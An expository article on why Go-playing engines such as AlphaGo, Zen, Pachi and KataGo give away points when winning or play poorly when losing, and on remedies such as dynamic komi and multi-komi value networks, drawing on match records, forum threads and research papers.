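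AlphaGo didn't always let its lead shrink to almost nothing. Lee was more than 10 points behind when he resigned game 2, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). An engine that doesn't take the margin into account doesn't aim for a small one either, and the size of its lead is a by-product of moves chosen for other reasons.

### Game 4

Lee won the fourth game, on March 13, and it became the best-known example of an engine playing badly when behind. AlphaGo had Black, so its moves have odd numbers. The game went as follows:

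1. **Moves 1 to 77.** AlphaGo built a large framework in the center and held a strong position.
2. **Move 78.** Lee placed a stone at the 11-11 point, wedged between black stones in the center. In a statement reprinted by History of Information, DeepMind put the chance of anyone playing this move at 1 in 10,000.
3. **Move 79.** AlphaGo replied after about a minute, its usual time. Its value network gave it a win rate of around 70%.
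4. **Moves 80 to 86.** The fight turned against AlphaGo, but its win rate hadn't yet collapsed.
5. **Move 87.** AlphaGo's win rate fell sharply. It took longer than usual over this move, then played a threat that Lee could easily refute.
6. **Moves 88 to 180.** AlphaGo played more moves that lost points, including another failed threat at move 161, and resigned after move 180.

Hassabis posted the figures for moves 79 and 87 on Twitter. His first message, quoted in 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo [Video]*, placed the confusion at move 87. He then corrected himself and put the mistake at move 79. According to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016), he also explained that when he wrote that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, he meant only the output of its value network.

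Move 79 was therefore a misjudgment in a complicated fight rather than a desperate move, since AlphaGo was the favorite by its own estimate. Some strong players believed that Lee's wedge had a refutation. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, apetresc (2016) asked whether White could have done any better than a risky fight for survival if AlphaGo had answered at L10 instead of K10. Solomon, a 5-dan amateur, argued in the same thread that L10 was the stronger reply. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, Garlock (2016) reported that Redmond, an American professional who had commented on the game live, also concluded on review that the wedge didn't work. But the refutation was hard to find, and another member of the thread reported that An Younggil hadn't seen L10 while watching the game.

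DeepMind's Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board during the match, discussed the mistake in a talk at Leiden University that June. His slide suggested, with question marks, that the right answer may have been too deep in the search tree or that the value network may have seen too few similar positions in training. The thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016) includes a summary of the talk by a member called yoyoma, who understood that DeepMind had fixed the problem mostly through more training. The training gap in the second explanation is different from the shortage of decided positions that resignation causes, because this position was an open fight in the middle of the game.

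The moves from 87 onward are better examples of desperate play. Kierulf said that threats such as moves 87 and 161 lost points or at least reduced later opportunities. The British Go Association's report also describes strange moves that lost points, "seemingly to test Lee." According to apetresc, AlphaGo threw away all its *aji*, the Go term for possibilities around stones that may become useful later. A player who needs the opponent to make a mistake would normally preserve these possibilities, because they give the opponent more chances to go wrong. Throwing them away is evidence that the moves were not good gambles.

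Saturation doesn't explain them well either. If AlphaGo's resignation threshold was still a 10% win rate, as it had been against Fan Hui, its win rate stayed above that level for most of the 90 or so moves after the collapse. In the same bell-curve example, one point on the board changes a 10% win rate by about 1.8 percentage points, almost half as much as in an even game. AlphaGo should therefore have been able to detect that a useless threat lost a point, unless something else inflated the threat's value.

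Kierulf's explanation, that the search gave too much weight to replies that ignored the threat, would account for that inflation. The horizon effect might also have contributed, since AlphaGo played the first failed threat on the same move that its win rate fell. We would need the search data for move 87 to choose between these explanations.

Game 4 is good evidence that AlphaGo played badly when behind, but not that it was gambling rationally. AlphaGo got into trouble by overestimating its chances in a fight, and afterwards it probably overestimated how likely its tricks were to work.

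### Game 5

Two days later AlphaGo, playing White, appeared to blunder again, this time in a game it won. *Game 5* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), a commentary that DeepMind published, reports AlphaGo's win rate at several points. Fan Hui wrote it with analysis by two other professionals.

| After move | AlphaGo's win rate |
|---|---|
| 26 | 56% |
| 68 | above 70% |
| 80 | 76% |
| 90 | 84% |
| 106 | 86% |
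| 144 | 92% |

At move 58, AlphaGo played an exchange that killed its own group. Fan checked the data and found that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4," because its win rate had barely changed. He called the choice foolish for a human looking for the best move, but added that White was by no means behind. The dead stones later made a strong move possible at the bottom of the board. According to the British Go Association, Redmond valued what seems to be the same mistake at about 5 points.

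At this stage, a 5-point loss should have visibly lowered the win rate. Suppose AlphaGo was still at 56% and the standard deviation of the final margin was 20 points, a generous allowance for so early in the game. Losing 5 points would have reduced its win rate to about 46%. Since the win rate barely changed, AlphaGo may have gained enough elsewhere to offset the loss, its evaluation may have missed the loss, or the earlier figure may have already accounted for the exchange. Saturation isn't a plausible cause at 56%, and nothing in the commentary suggests that AlphaGo gave up the stones for safety.

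Move 100 is a better candidate for a safety move. AlphaGo's win rate was between 84% and 86%, and it chose a solid jump rather than protecting its territory in the center. Fan took this as a sign that AlphaGo's evaluation was very favorable. He also wrote that the gap was small by move 144 but that AlphaGo's endgame analysis was trustworthy. Lee resigned after move 280, about 2.5 points behind with only half-point moves left. A 92% win rate at move 144 is compatible with such a narrow lead, so the small margin doesn't prove that AlphaGo had given points away.

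### Zen and Crazy Stone in 2016

The forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (Uberdude, 2016) began in July 2016, after the program Zen beat a professional with two handicap stones. A 5-dan amateur called macelee, who had played about 30 games against commercial programs, wrote that they gave up points easily when leading and didn't know what to do when behind. He also reported that Zen had led most of a recent two-stone game against the professional Li Yuanqun but lost it through a "silly" endgame move.

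In several games against Crazy Stone, macelee had built a lead of only a few points when the program "entered a crazy mode" and went on to lose by more than 100. It added moves to groups that died anyway and left urgent moves unanswered. We would expect losses that large from an engine whose choice of moves doesn't depend on the margin of defeat. It isn't clear that these moves were gambles, though, since leaving an urgent move unanswered gives the opponent an easy gain rather than a difficult problem.

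Another member, lightvector, who had followed computer Go research for many years, described three stages of losing. His figures are rough estimates from watching programs play, and he noted that they vary by program and position.

| Position | Win rate in playouts | Real chance of winning | Typical play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly behind | 40–50% | Generally lower than in playouts | Usually all right; keeps the game tense and complicated |
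| Further behind | 30–45% | Perhaps 5–20% | Often poor; tries tricks that are easy to refute |
| Nearly lost | Below 30% | Close to zero | Nothing works, so the choice hardly matters |

The middle row helps to separate the causes because a playout win rate of 30–45% is far from saturated. The program could still distinguish good moves from bad ones if its estimates were right, but the playouts made its position look much better than it was. Lightvector explained that human opponents are much less likely to make a mistake the simpler and more extreme it is, while in playouts the likelihood falls more slowly. A program that needs a large mistake therefore aims for one that a competent human would almost never make.

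The top row describes behavior closer to how a strong human player rationally takes risks. So Macelee's complaint and lightvector's praise may both be accurate, but for different stages of a game.

Lightvector also offered a reason for slack play. He compared the play in the strongest programs' playouts to that of a middling amateur who moves as fast as possible and sometimes clicks on the wrong point. A program that is ahead raises its win rate by making its essential territory safe even for such a player. Strong opponents consider the move wasted because they know the territory was already safe. The program trades points for safety, as a sensible player would, but it protects itself against mistakes it would never make. He recalled that AlphaGo also made many obvious endgame "mistakes" when ahead, losing points without affecting the result, but he didn't identify the moves.

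By then, he thought, desperate moves had become a less serious problem. Networks trained to imitate strong players rarely suggest the silliest moves, so the search spends little time on them. This made the tricks look less absurd, but the programs were no better at predicting which mistakes their opponents were likely to make.

In November 2016 a newer version, Deep Zen Go, played three games against Cho Chikun, a leading professional of the 1980s, and lost two of them. The third game resembles AlphaGo's loss to Lee. Around move 137, Zen's win rate was 64%, and it counted a large white group on the right as its own. According to the University of Alberta's notes, Zen's playouts missed Cho's best defensive sequences. As the search found the problem, the win rate dropped, and Zen's moves 156 and 158 gained so little that Cho guessed the program was in trouble. After move 164 the win rate was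 48%. Three moves later Cho cut off the group, and Zen's operator resigned.

The weak moves came while Zen's win rate was in the middle of its range, so saturation is an unlikely cause here as well. Zen had misjudged a group and played unhelpful moves as its estimate fell, as an observer would expect to see with the horizon effect. According to the notes, a program of this type usually loses once its win rate drops below 55%, so Zen's 48% did not mean the game was roughly even.

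### The half-point win over Ke Jie

AlphaGo's next public match was against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. AlphaGo won all three games. It won the first by half a point, after the players had filled even the neutral points between their territories, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* (2017).

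At the press conference, Hassabis explained the margin by saying that "AlphaGo always tries to maximize its probability of winning" rather than the size of the win. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) took this to mean that AlphaGo had traded points for safety. That may be right, but the same objective would also produce a narrow win through indifference to the margin, with no gain in safety. The game may also have been close, and we can't tell from the score alone which explanation is correct.

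The scoring system also makes half-point wins more common. A full-size board has 361 intersections, so if each counts for one player or the other, the difference between the two totals is odd. After a komi of 7.5, White can win by 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5 points, but not by 1.5 or 3.5. Each intersection that changes hands shifts the margin by two points, because one player gains a point and the other loses one. A player who wins by half a point may therefore have given away only one intersection, or none.

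AlphaGo's own estimates are better documented for the second game. In a Google press release, its lead researcher, David Silver, said that AlphaGo had evaluated the game as perfectly balanced, with Ke perhaps slightly better after the opening, and did not predict its own win until near the end. In a game that close, fighting for points improves an engine's chance of winning. Slack play would make sense only in the closing stage, and a small lead at that point may never have been larger.

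### AlphaGo's games against itself

Stronger evidence of indifference comes from games in which AlphaGo played both sides. DeepMind released 50 of them after the match in Wuzhen (Google, *AlphaGo's next move*, 2017), and Redmond reviewed AlphaGo's self-play games on YouTube. By one viewer's account, he often found the winning side losing points carelessly near the end. It might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with about 20 moves to go, then play enough inferior moves to win by only half a point, though these moves never cost it the game.

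Redmond attributed this to the objective, since AlphaGo was certain to win either way. The viewer added that giving up the points did not reduce the risk. If so, the moves reflect indifference between options with practically the same win rate, because a preference for safety can't explain them and neither can a desperate search for tricks, as the side that lost the points was winning. Such indifference matches the earlier calculation for an engine with a 2.5-point lead late in the game.

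AlphaGo's move selection suggests how it would settle such ties. Its search gives a bonus to rarely visited moves, and the bonus is larger for moves to which the policy network assigns a high probability. When several moves have equal values, only the bonus separates them, so most visits go to the move with the highest probability, and AlphaGo plays it. Its slack moves may therefore have been ones to which the policy network assigned a high probability, rather than random choices, even though another move was worth more points.

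The case still depends on Redmond's judgment that the moves added no safety. He could judge this well because few possibilities remain in the last 20 moves, and a professional can read most of them. But a move that raised AlphaGo's win rate by a hundredth of a percentage point would be the better move for AlphaGo, even though it would look pointless to him.

Leela Zero learned from the same win-or-loss reward, so it should show the same indifference in decided positions. This prediction is based on its training rather than on its games.

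### Problems with the evidence

Observers noticed nearly all of these moves because they looked strange. None counted how often the same engine played such moves in even positions, so we can't calculate how much more common they become when it is far ahead or behind. There are also few famous games. AlphaGo lost only one of its eight games against Lee and Ke, so everything said about how it played when losing in those matches comes from game 4 against Lee.

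Human commentators can't reliably identify a stronger player's mistakes. During game 2 against Lee, professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, while AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning rose steadily through the second half. Redmond called Lee's move 78 brilliant on the day, but by the next day he had decided that it didn't work. Observers who know that an engine maximizes its chance of winning can also use that fact to explain almost any odd move, including a mistake.

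These matches don't show how the same engine would have played under a different reward. The SAI experiments came close to this comparison on a 9 by 9 board, but nobody replayed game 4 with a version of AlphaGo that valued points. DeepMind's published figures would be more useful if they included the moves AlphaGo rejected. If a slack move and the obvious alternative had nearly identical win rates, saturation would be the likely cause. If the slack move had a clearly higher win rate, AlphaGo chose it because its search rated it safer.

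## Does slack play ever cost a game?

Go players and programmers disagree about whether the points an engine gives away matter. Some argue that a half-point win counts as much as a larger one, so an engine that judges the position correctly loses nothing by winning narrowly. Others argue that a larger lead protects the engine against its own mistakes. Which side is right depends on how far we can trust a win rate close to 100%.

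### A lead as a reserve

Suppose an engine estimates near the end of a game that it leads by 4.5 points, and its win rate is practically 100%. In 3% of such positions, however, it has miscounted some part of the board by 2 points in its own favor. It still wins those games by 2.5 points if it keeps its lead, but loses them by 1.5 if it has let the lead shrink to half a point. The win rate doesn't reflect this risk, because it comes from the same evaluation that contains the error.

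A programmer with his own Go engine made a similar case on the Go programmers' mailing list in 2019. He agreed that playout programs that counted wins had beaten those that maximized points, but thought people had overstated this into a rule that programs should ignore points. He wrote that programs sometimes lose games because of slack play. He argued that a bigger lead should make winning easier, and that each lost point brings the game closer to the line between winning and losing, where playouts don't reliably distinguish the two.

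Extra points make up for only small mistakes, though. A few more would not have saved AlphaGo after it misjudged the central fight in its fourth game against Lee Sedol.

In the 2017 forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Novack argued that maximizing the probability of winning is the right goal, and that humans count points only because they can't calculate that probability. Spight replied that programs can't calculate it either, because their win rates rest on assumptions. Two years later, in Gomoto's thread *Score mean versus probability*, Spight added that a different opponent might exploit blind spots that an engine shares with its self-play opponent.

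David Wu, who wrote KataGo, gave the best defense of slack play in the 2017 thread, posting as lightvector. He argued that giving up points never loses a game on its own. The engine must also have wrongly judged that it didn't need those points, or it would have kept them. Correcting that misjudgment prevents the loss as surely as keeping the points would, and it also makes the engine stronger in the rest of its play. Programmers were therefore right to spend little time on silly endgame moves.

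This is a good argument about how programmers should spend their time, but the lost points can still cost a game. If a loss requires both a misjudgment and a wasted lead, preventing either one saves the game, and no programmer has yet removed all the misjudgments.

### Games that engines lost this way

Lightvector described slack play costing Zen and other programs some games when they played at a strong amateur level. A blind spot made them overestimate their position in one part of the board. At first this didn't matter, because they were winning anyway, but they gave up points elsewhere until their lead no longer covered the error.

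Uberdude, a 4-dan amateur, replied that this still happened after Zen reached the level of top professionals. In a game against the South Korean professional Park Junghwan, Zen was ahead by roughly the value of komi, according to another professional, but it lost part of that lead, probably through slack play. It then lost more by mistaking some dead stones for part of a standoff in which neither side could capture the other. Confusion over komi and scoring rules also contributed, so we can't say how much of the defeat was due to slack moves.

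Spight wrote in 2019 that he knew of no case where a top engine would have lost to a human because it gave up a few endgame points. The nearest example he could recall was an engine that lost by half a point after filling in a point of its own territory. But the game used territory scoring, while the engine was playing under rules where that move lost no points. His statement is consistent with the reports about Zen, which all involve a misjudgment.

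Spight pointed out that AlphaGo's move 264 in its fifth game against Lee was worth 1 point when a move worth 1.25 was available. AlphaGo won anyway, and the choice may not have changed the final score. But the same small endgame error could have lost the game if the rest of the board had been different.

### Breaking near-ties by points

Playing for every point is not a good remedy. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a version of Leela Zero on the 9 by 9 board to predict the score difference instead of the winner. After 1.4 million self-play games it had stopped improving and was weaker than their win-based engine, SAI. It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, despite holding a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its margin when it could have settled for a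 narrow win, and lost as a result. This was a single training run, so other settings might have worked better, but we would expect an engine that maximizes points to overreach.

A forum member called uPWarrior proposed a compromise in Spight and Novack's thread. The engine would estimate the win rate and score margin for each move. If the estimates favored different moves, it would choose the one worth more points, as long as this lowered the win rate by less than a small threshold, such as 0.01 percentage points. He argued that the extra points would be a buffer against blind spots, and might be worth more than the tiny probability given up.

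In the example of the 4.5-point lead, keeping the points saves 3% of games, which is 300 times the drop in win rate that uPWarrior was willing to accept. The 3% is only an assumption, but keeping the buffer would still save more games than it lost if such errors occurred in one game in 5,000. A threshold of 0.01 percentage points is also smaller than the noise in most searches. At a win rate of 99.9%, a program needs about 100,000 playouts per move to reduce the typical error to that level. uPWarrior suggested deriving the threshold from the engine's uncertainty, which would deal with this problem.

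Mitsun preferred to give larger wins slightly more weight in training while still valuing every win far above every loss. He doubted that this would make the engine win more often. Nobody in the thread tested either proposal.

### The same endgame in close and decided games

Checking whether an engine has made an endgame error normally requires a stronger player, and there may not be one. Researchers therefore use endgames they can solve exactly. These consist of small areas that don't affect each other, so mathematicians can work out the value of each area and combine the results.

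Nakamura and Ishida (2015), in *Finding Optimal Variations using Difference Games in MCTS*, tested playout programs on 14 pairs of such problems, most of them adapted from a Japanese Go magazine. Both problems in a pair contained the same endgame with the same best move for Black. In one, Black won only by finding that move. In the other, they changed the rest of the board so that Black was far ahead and would win with any reasonable move, or even by passing. Each program tried every problem 100 times. On average, they found the best move this often:

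| Program | Best move decides the game | Game already won |
|---|---|---|
| Fuego | 100% | 53% |
| Pachi | 100% | 48% |
| Pachi with dynamic komi | 98% | 62% |
| libEGO | 99% | 43% |
| libEGO with difference games | 66% | 71% |

Fuego and Pachi never missed the best move when the game depended on it. In a second version of the problems, where Black would win with or without that move, Fuego still found it every time in seven of the 14 problems, but at most 29% of the time in the other seven. The programs could solve these endgames, and failed only when missing the best move didn't lower their chance of winning. This supports the view that slack play is harmless when the engine judges the result correctly. The results don't show whether a lead is useful as a reserve, because Black's win in the second version was safe by design.

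Dynamic komi changes the komi inside the engine's own calculations so that the game looks close. It helped Pachi with a few of the problems. Nakamura and Ishida's own method, the difference game, makes the position exactly even:

1. The program places a copy of the board, with the colors swapped, next to the real one. A lead on one board is then an equal deficit on the other.
2. Black makes the first move of each playout on the real board.
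3. White replies on either board but may not copy Black's move on the swapped one. Otherwise White could keep copying and force a tie, and the program would learn nothing about the move.
4. The players then move freely on both boards, and the sum of the two scores decides the winner.

The method raised libEGO's success from 43% to 71% in won games, but lowered it from 99% to 66% in close ones, where every miss loses the game. It also took about 7.5 times as long per move. Nakamura and Ishida suggest that the drop in close games occurs partly because the better of two moves sometimes depends on the rest of the board, which the swapped copy cancels out. A method that finds the best move in general can therefore miss the move that wins a particular game.

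### KataGo against a perfect solver

Spight doubted in Gomoto's thread that any top engine could solve every problem in *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested this with the book's 22 endgame problems and a program that solves such endgames exactly. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play, so losing even one point costs White the game.

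They used four sets of positions:

- the 22 original problems
- modified versions of the same problems, in which safe stones separate the areas so that the solver can handle them
- 126 "perfect games" positions, which they obtained by letting the solver play out nine of the modified problems
- 371 positions from simplified versions of problem C.11, which has 29 separate areas

The strong network had 18 blocks of layers and a rating of about 13,489 on KataGo's own scale, and the weak one had 6 blocks and a rating of about 7,098. Husna and Müller ran each network without search and with a search of 100 visits (a visit is one trial of the search). They averaged five runs. KataGo chose a wrong move this often:

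| Positions | Weak, no search | Strong, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 60.0% | 41.8% | 56.4% | 26.4% |
| Modified problems | 64.5% | 38.2% | 59.1% | 22.7% |
| Perfect games | 21.6% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 1.7% |
| C.11 subsets | 4.2% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

Every error in the first two rows turned a win into a loss. The other two sets are easier, partly because their positions often have 4 to 10 winning moves instead of one or two. They also include positions where Black, the losing side, is to move, and an error there loses only points.

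More search didn't reliably help. Husna and Müller doubled the search limit ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but still solved only about 60% of the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In modified problem C.11, it switched to a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one, and its win rates for the losing moves stayed high. In original problem C.3, it never found the only winning move, and it estimated White's chance of winning at below 40% whatever White played.

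They then had KataGo play against the solver from the easier positions. According to *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), the thesis behind the paper, KataGo kept the win in 109 of 120 games from the perfect-games set and in all 333 from the C.11 subsets. The thesis gives a limit of 100 visits for these games, while the paper gives 500. In a separate game, KataGo played the losing side and lost by 1.5 points instead of 0.5 because of an error.

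The 11 defeats are good evidence that a half-point lead isn't safe, even for a very strong engine in a nearly finished game. But they don't show that slack play caused the defeats. KataGo already gives some weight to points, and it started each game only half a point ahead, so it had no larger lead to waste. Its win-rate estimates in C.3 and C.11 were wrong, which suggests that it misjudged the positions. The solver also exploits every error, which a human opponent wouldn't, and the 120 starting positions came from only nine problems, so one weakness may account for several defeats.

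A better test of the reserve argument would give White 2 extra points in the same problems and count how many of the defeats disappeared. Running the problems on Leela Zero, which doesn't take the score into account, would show whether KataGo's use of the score helps. Neither experiment appears in the paper or the thesis.

Husna and Müller measured something close to what Spight complained about at move 264. In many positions, one move is at least as good as any other regardless of the rest of the board. With the strong network and 100 visits, KataGo chose such a move in only 73.8% of these positions in the C.11 subsets, but it always chose one that preserved the best possible result. About a quarter of its moves were therefore inferior in general but did not worsen the result of that game. In the perfect-games set, it chose such a move in 85% of these positions and preserved the best possible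 result in 97.6%.

Engines also misjudge decided positions in games that have no score margin. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solutions of Connect Four and Chomp. The programs learned to play well but did not routinely find perfect moves. The defense of slack play requires an engine that evaluates the result correctly, and such an engine is therefore hard to produce by self-play even in games much smaller than Go.

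### Errors in tournament games

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured errors in ordinary games instead of puzzles. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, they compared 200 games from computer Go tournaments with 200 games that human professionals played after 2016. They judged the moves with KataGo and counted a move as an error if it lost more than 3 points.

| | Engines | Professionals |
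|---|---|---|
| All moves, up to move 200 | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Only until the win rate first leaves 10–90% | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Cerioli and colleagues attribute the difference between the rows to slack moves by engines that are winning and desperate moves by engines that play on in lost positions, where a human would resign. This probably explains much of the difference, but they don't report the two kinds of move separately. The engines also ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so some of the errors may just be bad play by weak programs. And the engines' games usually left the 10–90% range soon after the opening. Professionals make almost no errors at that stage either, which could account for some of the engines' advantage in the second row.

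The study suggests that engines lose most of their points after the game is nearly decided, but it can't show how often they lose the game because of it. Measuring that would require following the games in which an engine passed 90%, lost points and was then beaten. The first row doesn't record who won, and the second leaves out everything after the engine passed 90%.

### The cost to people who study with an engine

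Slack moves can do harm even if the engine never loses a game because of them, since many Go players use engines as teachers. A student who copies slack moves learns to give up points that he or she will sooner or later need. Robert Jasiek wrote in the 2017 thread that correct endgame play matters even more if AlphaGo is to be a model for humans. Morandin and colleagues gave learning the best endgame moves as one reason to build an engine that aims for a high score.

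The win rate is also a poor measure of a student's own mistakes. In the bell-curve example, a mistake that costs 2 points has very different effects depending on the lead and on the standard deviation of the final margin:

| Situation | Standard deviation | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even game, opening | 20 points | 50% | 46% |
| Even game, late endgame | 2 points | 50% | 16% |
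| 10 points ahead, late endgame | 2 points | practically 100% | 99.997% |

A student who looks only at the win rate would think the second mistake was a disaster and overlook the third. Gomoto gave this as the reason for turning off KataGo's win rate and studying with its score estimate, where a 2-point mistake counts the same at every stage. *PGD* (2022), which describes a dataset of about 98,000 professional games, reports that engines without a score estimate work badly for analyzing human play because the win rate swings wildly when the game is close, so its analysis uses KataGo.

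The average score can mislead students too, because a small chance of a huge win raises it, as with the wild move in the earlier 9 by 9 example. Another member of Gomoto's thread, xela, therefore recommended looking mostly at the score but checking the win rate for such cases, and lightvector agreed. Spight preferred the median score, which would correctly show the wild move losing by 2.5 points.

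Nobody in these discussions measured whether studying with engines that maximize only their chance of winning made students worse at the endgame. Cerioli and colleagues cite research that links studying with AI to better moves overall, so any harm from slack moves is probably small compared with the benefits.

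## Can an engine be made to play as if the game were close?

For an engine that counts only wins, points matter most when the game is close. One family of corrections therefore makes the engine treat lopsided games as close. Every win still earns the same reward, but the programmer changes how many points the engine needs to win. If an engine that is 30 points ahead calculates as though its opponent had a 30-point bonus, an extra point raises its win rate as much as in an even game.

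Dynamic komi is a way to make an engine play as if the game were close. The engine gives imaginary bonus points to whichever player is behind. The real score stays the same, and the opponent need not know about the bonus.

People who used engines for analysis also did this by hand. The web page *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 and Go-Playing Programs*, which covers 2009 to 2011, explains that a suitable komi can make a program evaluate a lopsided position as balanced. Althöfer (2012) also discusses manual adjustment.

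### Why programmers were skeptical

Baudiš was most concerned about handicap games, which put a program in an extreme position from the first move. Some were exhibition games against professionals, and people judged computer Go partly by those games.

Players who weren't programmers had long suggested dynamic komi as a remedy. According to Baudiš, the programmers resisted because a false komi deliberately adds errors to the search, and they saw no rigorous way to choose its size. Stefan, a contributor to the Go programmers' mailing list, summed up the main objection in *One last rumination on dynamic komi*, writing that dynamic komi "ignores the true goal of winning by half a point." He accepted this criticism as valid, but also thought that programs far ahead or far behind played almost at random.

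By 2011, some programmers had tried to make an engine play as if the game were close by adjusting an imaginary komi. Many Faces of Go reduced it steadily over the course of a handicap game, and Hiroshi Yamashita had proposed a method for his program Aya that adjusted it to the expected score. Baudiš independently developed similar methods for Pachi, along with a third based on the win rate, and compared them.

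### Three methods in Pachi

The simplest method applies only to handicap games. It sets the extra komi by the formula

extra komi = 7 × handicap stones × (1 − move number / 200)

and uses none after move 200. If Pachi receives six stones, it starts by pretending that White has 42 extra points. The figure falls to 31.5 at move 50, 21 at move 100 and zero at move 200. A handicap stone is really worth about 14 points, so the method hides only about half of Black's advantage. The exact figure hardly mattered, since Pachi did about equally well with any value between 4 and 14 points per stone.

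The second method uses the average score of recent playouts. If Pachi is ahead by 12 points on average, it raises the komi by up to 12 points. How much of the 12 it applies depends on how full the board is:

share applied = 1 / (1 + exp(20 × (fraction of board filled − 0.75)))

When stones fill 40% of the board, the share is 99.9%, so the komi rises by practically the full 12 points. At 75% it rises by 6, and at 90% by only 0.6. (The thesis prints a plus sign where this formula has a minus, which would switch the method off from the first move.)

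The third method ignores the score and looks at the win rate. Pachi tries to keep its win rate between 45% and 50% by changing the komi one point at a time. Suppose it has Black and leads by 20 points, with a standard deviation of 10:

1. Its win rate is 97.7%, which is above 50%, so it adds a point of komi and searches further.
2. After 20 such steps, its win rate is 50%. An extra point on the board now adds 4 percentage points to the win rate instead of 0.5.
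3. The search finds a good reply for White that reduces Black's lead to 18 points. With 20 points of extra komi, the win rate drops to 42%.
4. This is below 45%, so Pachi reduces the extra komi to 19 points, which brings the win rate back to 46%.
5. Pachi records that 20 points was too much and won't burden itself with that many again.

Baudiš calls the record in the last step a ratchet. Without it, Pachi could keep raising and lowering the komi near the end of a game, when one more point can turn an almost certain win into an almost certain loss. The ratchet doesn't apply when Pachi is behind and giving itself points, because Baudiš wanted it to keep trying to get back to an even game. He capped that bonus at 30 points, since with a larger one the search would no longer reflect the real position. Pachi also stops giving itself points in the last 5% of the game, so that it can recognize a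 lost position and resign.

Baudiš found that a target range of 45% to 50% worked best, which makes Pachi play as if it were slightly behind. He called this curious. The win rate now stays roughly constant, so it no longer shows who is winning. The extra komi can be used for that instead, because it roughly matches the lead in points.

Both adjustable methods were unstable early in the game, so Pachi used the handicap formula for the first 20 moves. After that, changing the komi several times during the search for a single move worked best. This mixed results from different komi values in the same search tree, the kind of inaccuracy programmers had feared, but it did little harm. Baudiš (2011) offered a conjecture about how well search trees tolerate such changes.

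### Pachi's results

Baudiš tested these methods on the full board. In even games, they won this often:

| Pachi's method | Opponent | Time per game | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dynamic komi | GNU Go | 3.6 minutes | 27.3% ± 3.2 |
| Average score | GNU Go | 3.6 minutes | 26.3% ± 2.0 |
| Win rate | GNU Go | 3.6 minutes | 29.0% ± 2.6 |
| Average score | Pachi without dynamic komi | 3.6 minutes | 46.0% ± 2.0 |
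| Win rate | Pachi without dynamic komi | 3.6 minutes | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| Win rate | Pachi without dynamic komi | 10 minutes | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| Win rate | Pachi without dynamic komi | 20 minutes | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| Win rate | Pachi without dynamic komi | 30 minutes | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

The average-score method made Pachi slightly weaker, while the win-rate method made it stronger, at least against itself. The difference of 1.7 percentage points against GNU Go could easily be chance, although Baudiš believed, based on his many other tests, that the improvement was small but real. We wouldn't expect a large improvement in even games, because dynamic komi matters most once one side is well ahead.

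The gains were larger in handicap games. Baudiš's graphs show that both the handicap formula and the win-rate method clearly helped Pachi when it received stones from GNU Go. When Pachi gave stones to GNU Go on its weakest setting, only the win-rate method helped.

Even with dynamic komi, Pachi used its handicap stones poorly. GNU Go's weakest setting did better than Pachi when each received the same number of stones from GNU Go at full strength. GNU Go was a traditional program without Monte Carlo search, so the comparison suggests that Monte Carlo programs still needed much improvement in handicap games. Baudiš warned, though, that games between two versions of one program may produce unusual results.

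These tests measure wins, so they don't directly show whether Pachi gave away fewer points. Its improvement on Nakamura and Ishida's endgame problems, set in games that were already won, is better evidence that it did.

### One network for 41 komi values

A program that relies only on playouts can easily change its komi by counting the finished boards differently, but a value network trained at a komi of 7.5 can't, because its output is based on that komi. This caused trouble for DeepZenGo, the program that had played Cho Chikun, in March 2017, when it lost to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting at a komi of 6.5 using a value network trained on games at 7.5. In the mailing-list thread *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting* (2017), one member asked whether fixing this would mean training a new network from scratch. One of DeepZenGo's developers instead proposed running the playouts at 5.5, so that averaging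 their results with the network's output would behave like a komi of 6.5.

*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Ti-Rong Wu et al., 2017) describes a more general solution. A single network has 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. It learned from 30 million self-play games, which continued until the owner of every point was clear. A game that Black finished with 3 more points on the board than White counted as a win for Black at every komi up to 2.5 and a loss at every komi from 3.5 upward.

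For a position from that game, the network gave Black these chances:

| Komi | Black's win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.9% |
| 2.5 | 59.9% |
| 3.5 | 51.2% |
| 4.5 | 51.1% |
| 5.5 | 42.4% |
| 6.5 | 42.4% |
| 7.5 | 34.0% |

The win rate crosses 50% between komi values of 4.5 and 5.5, so the network predicted that Black would finish 5 points ahead on the board, 2 more than the real result. In games between humans, such predictions were within 3 points of the final result about 20% of the time at the start and 75% near the end. Some neighboring komi values have almost the same win rate because the score difference on the board is nearly always odd.

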